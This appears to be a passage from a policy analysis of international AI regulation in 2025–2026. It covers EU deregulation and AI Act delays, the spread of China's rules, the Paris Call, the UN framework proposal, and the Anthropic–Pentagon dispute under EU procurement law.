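Abiri argues that the US-China race has weakened regulation well beyond the two countries, and that Trump has pressed allies to deregulate. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In the same speech he accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces.

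That week the European Commission gave up its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped consumers sue over harm from AI. The timing is suggestive, but the Commission announced the decision in its annual work programme, which officials would have been preparing before Vance spoke. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, attributed the decision to a new focus on competitiveness and less bureaucracy, according to InnovationAus' *Is the Paris AI Declaration as vulnerable as the climate accord?*

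In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring would move from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission gave mostly practical reasons: the technical standards companies needed were late, some countries had not chosen their regulators, and simpler rules would save businesses money. The proposal kept the main duties on developers of general-purpose models.

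The talk of competitiveness does reflect competition with the United States and China. Mario Draghi's 2024 report, which shaped much of the Commission's economic programme and was written for it, compared Europe with both countries and criticised the burden of EU regulation. But his main worry was slow growth. Companies had also been complaining about the AI Act on commercial grounds for years. Abiri himself cites a 2023 report that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply.

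A military motive would also explain the changes poorly. Besliu reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and other leaders now treat AI as a strategic capability, and that the EU is rapidly raising defence investment. But the AI Act already exempts purely military systems, so delaying it does little for European armies. The delay could help companies that sell to both civilian and military buyers, though the Commission did not give this as its main reason. Abiri is right that rivalry between the great powers made deregulation easier to defend in Europe, but the stated reasons concern economic competition and late paperwork more than a security race.

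### Whether China's rules are spreading

China's civilian rules have unusual features, such as the algorithm registry and the numerical tests for forbidden political content. Another country enacting either one would be good evidence of copying. Wong and Fedasiuk warn that China's approach is spreading, but most of their evidence is Beijing's diplomatic initiatives and the popularity of Chinese models. They acknowledge that China's engagement may have been more performative than substantive.

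Vietnam, like China, has a ruling Communist Party that censors the internet, so it had a political motive to follow China's AI rules closely. Its 2018 cybersecurity law drew many comparisons with the one China had brought into force a year earlier. But its AI law took much of its structure from elsewhere and looks more European, sorting systems into high, medium and low risk.

Labelling rules for AI-generated content are weaker evidence that other countries are following China. China has required labels since September 2025 and South Korea since January 2026, but the EU had already included a labelling requirement in its 2024 AI Act. A government worried about fake videos might also adopt such a rule without copying another country.

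Membership of WAICO, China's new AI organisation, has grown faster than any copying of China's AI laws, reaching 38 countries by November. Countries may join for training, computing or good relations with Beijing, and membership does not require them to adopt China's domestic rules. There is no clear public case of a member enacting a Chinese-style AI law because it joined, and for now China's rules reach other countries mostly through its products.

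### The Paris Call

Macron brought governments and AI companies together on 9 November 2026 to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary attended.

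Developers promised to publish their models' capabilities and known limits and risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, strengthen internal oversight and set up ways to shut the models down. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) adds that the tests will focus on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a public database.

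*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and many of the companies had already made similar promises. It may still become stronger. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (dpa-AFX) reports that later that month Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before they can enter a market. If the EU required this, Google and Meta would have to follow the principles whether or not they signed.

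None of the commitments that ABC Color lists concerns how armies use AI. An earlier declaration from Paris, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has a note explicitly limiting it to civil uses.

The promise to build shutdown mechanisms could still clash with Trump's Memorandum 11, which rules out a vendor's off switch on military systems. OpenAI and Microsoft signed the promise, and both supply the Pentagon. They could satisfy both the promise and the memorandum by keeping a switch for their public models and handing control of the military versions to the Pentagon. The promise would then be weakest in some of the most dangerous uses.

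### The UN Secretary-General's call

Support for global rules had been growing at the UN since September, when 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, asked members to explore creating an international institution for AI. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) says the institution would set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when models cross capability thresholds. Trump rejected global control of AI on the same day as the countries' request.

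On 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a common framework for AI risks within a year. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that he wants shared approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot do this work themselves. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. According to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, he said high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have only six.

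Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to take part, and no list of countries that had formally backed the appeal. Guterres also proposed a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, aiming for about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the summit's declaration listed no donors. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

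The summit left out military AI, although Guterres repeated his demand there for a ban on autonomous weapons. According to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*, he had also told the Security Council that technology companies should recognise that they may be legally responsible when their products contribute to violations of the law of war. The proposed framework does not include this duty.

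Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, demanded that buyers be able to switch off a foreign model in an emergency, and that sellers have to accept this as a condition of purchase. Like the Pentagon, she wants the government that relies on a model to control it. The Pentagon can insist because it is a huge customer with several suppliers to choose from, but Barbados would probably need many other countries to join its demand.

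### The Anthropic dispute under European procurement law

Constantin argues that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon could not happen the same way in Europe. The AI Act excludes military systems, so a European company that refused a military use would rely on its contract. It would have no designation to challenge or regulator to appeal to.

She is mostly right, but European law has something close to a designation. Under the EU's 2009 directive on defence procurement, a ministry may exclude a bidder it considers too unreliable for risks to national security to be ruled out, and it may rely on secret evidence. The exclusion applies to a particular contract, and the bidder can challenge it before a national court or review body.

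A German ministry that wanted an any-lawful-use clause could put it in the tender, and a company that refused would not get the contract. If the ministry demanded the clause after signing, as the Pentagon did, it might have to hold a new competition, because the EU procurement directive restricts large changes to public contracts. It could also end the contract on whatever terms the two sides had agreed. The directive gives a minister no power to order, as Hegseth did, that every other defence contractor stop doing business with the company.

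Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, points out that the Pentagon could also have taken the ordinary step of ending the contract or reopening the competition, but chose a law previously used against vendors linked to adversaries, such as Huawei. The difference therefore lies partly in officials' choices, and a determined European government would also have some room to act. EU countries can set procurement rules aside to protect essential security interests, although the EU's highest court reads that exception narrowly. Many intelligence contracts fall outside the directive.

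European companies would also have to negotiate without much of a model to follow. ECO's *5 pontos sobre a tensão Pentágono vs Anthropic*, a Portuguese commentary, notes that Europe has no standard clauses for military AI and warns that this could leave its countries with conflicting terms and more dependence on foreign suppliers. A large developer could bargain with each ministry separately, but a start-up whose main customer is one defence ministry would probably have to accept that ministry's terms.
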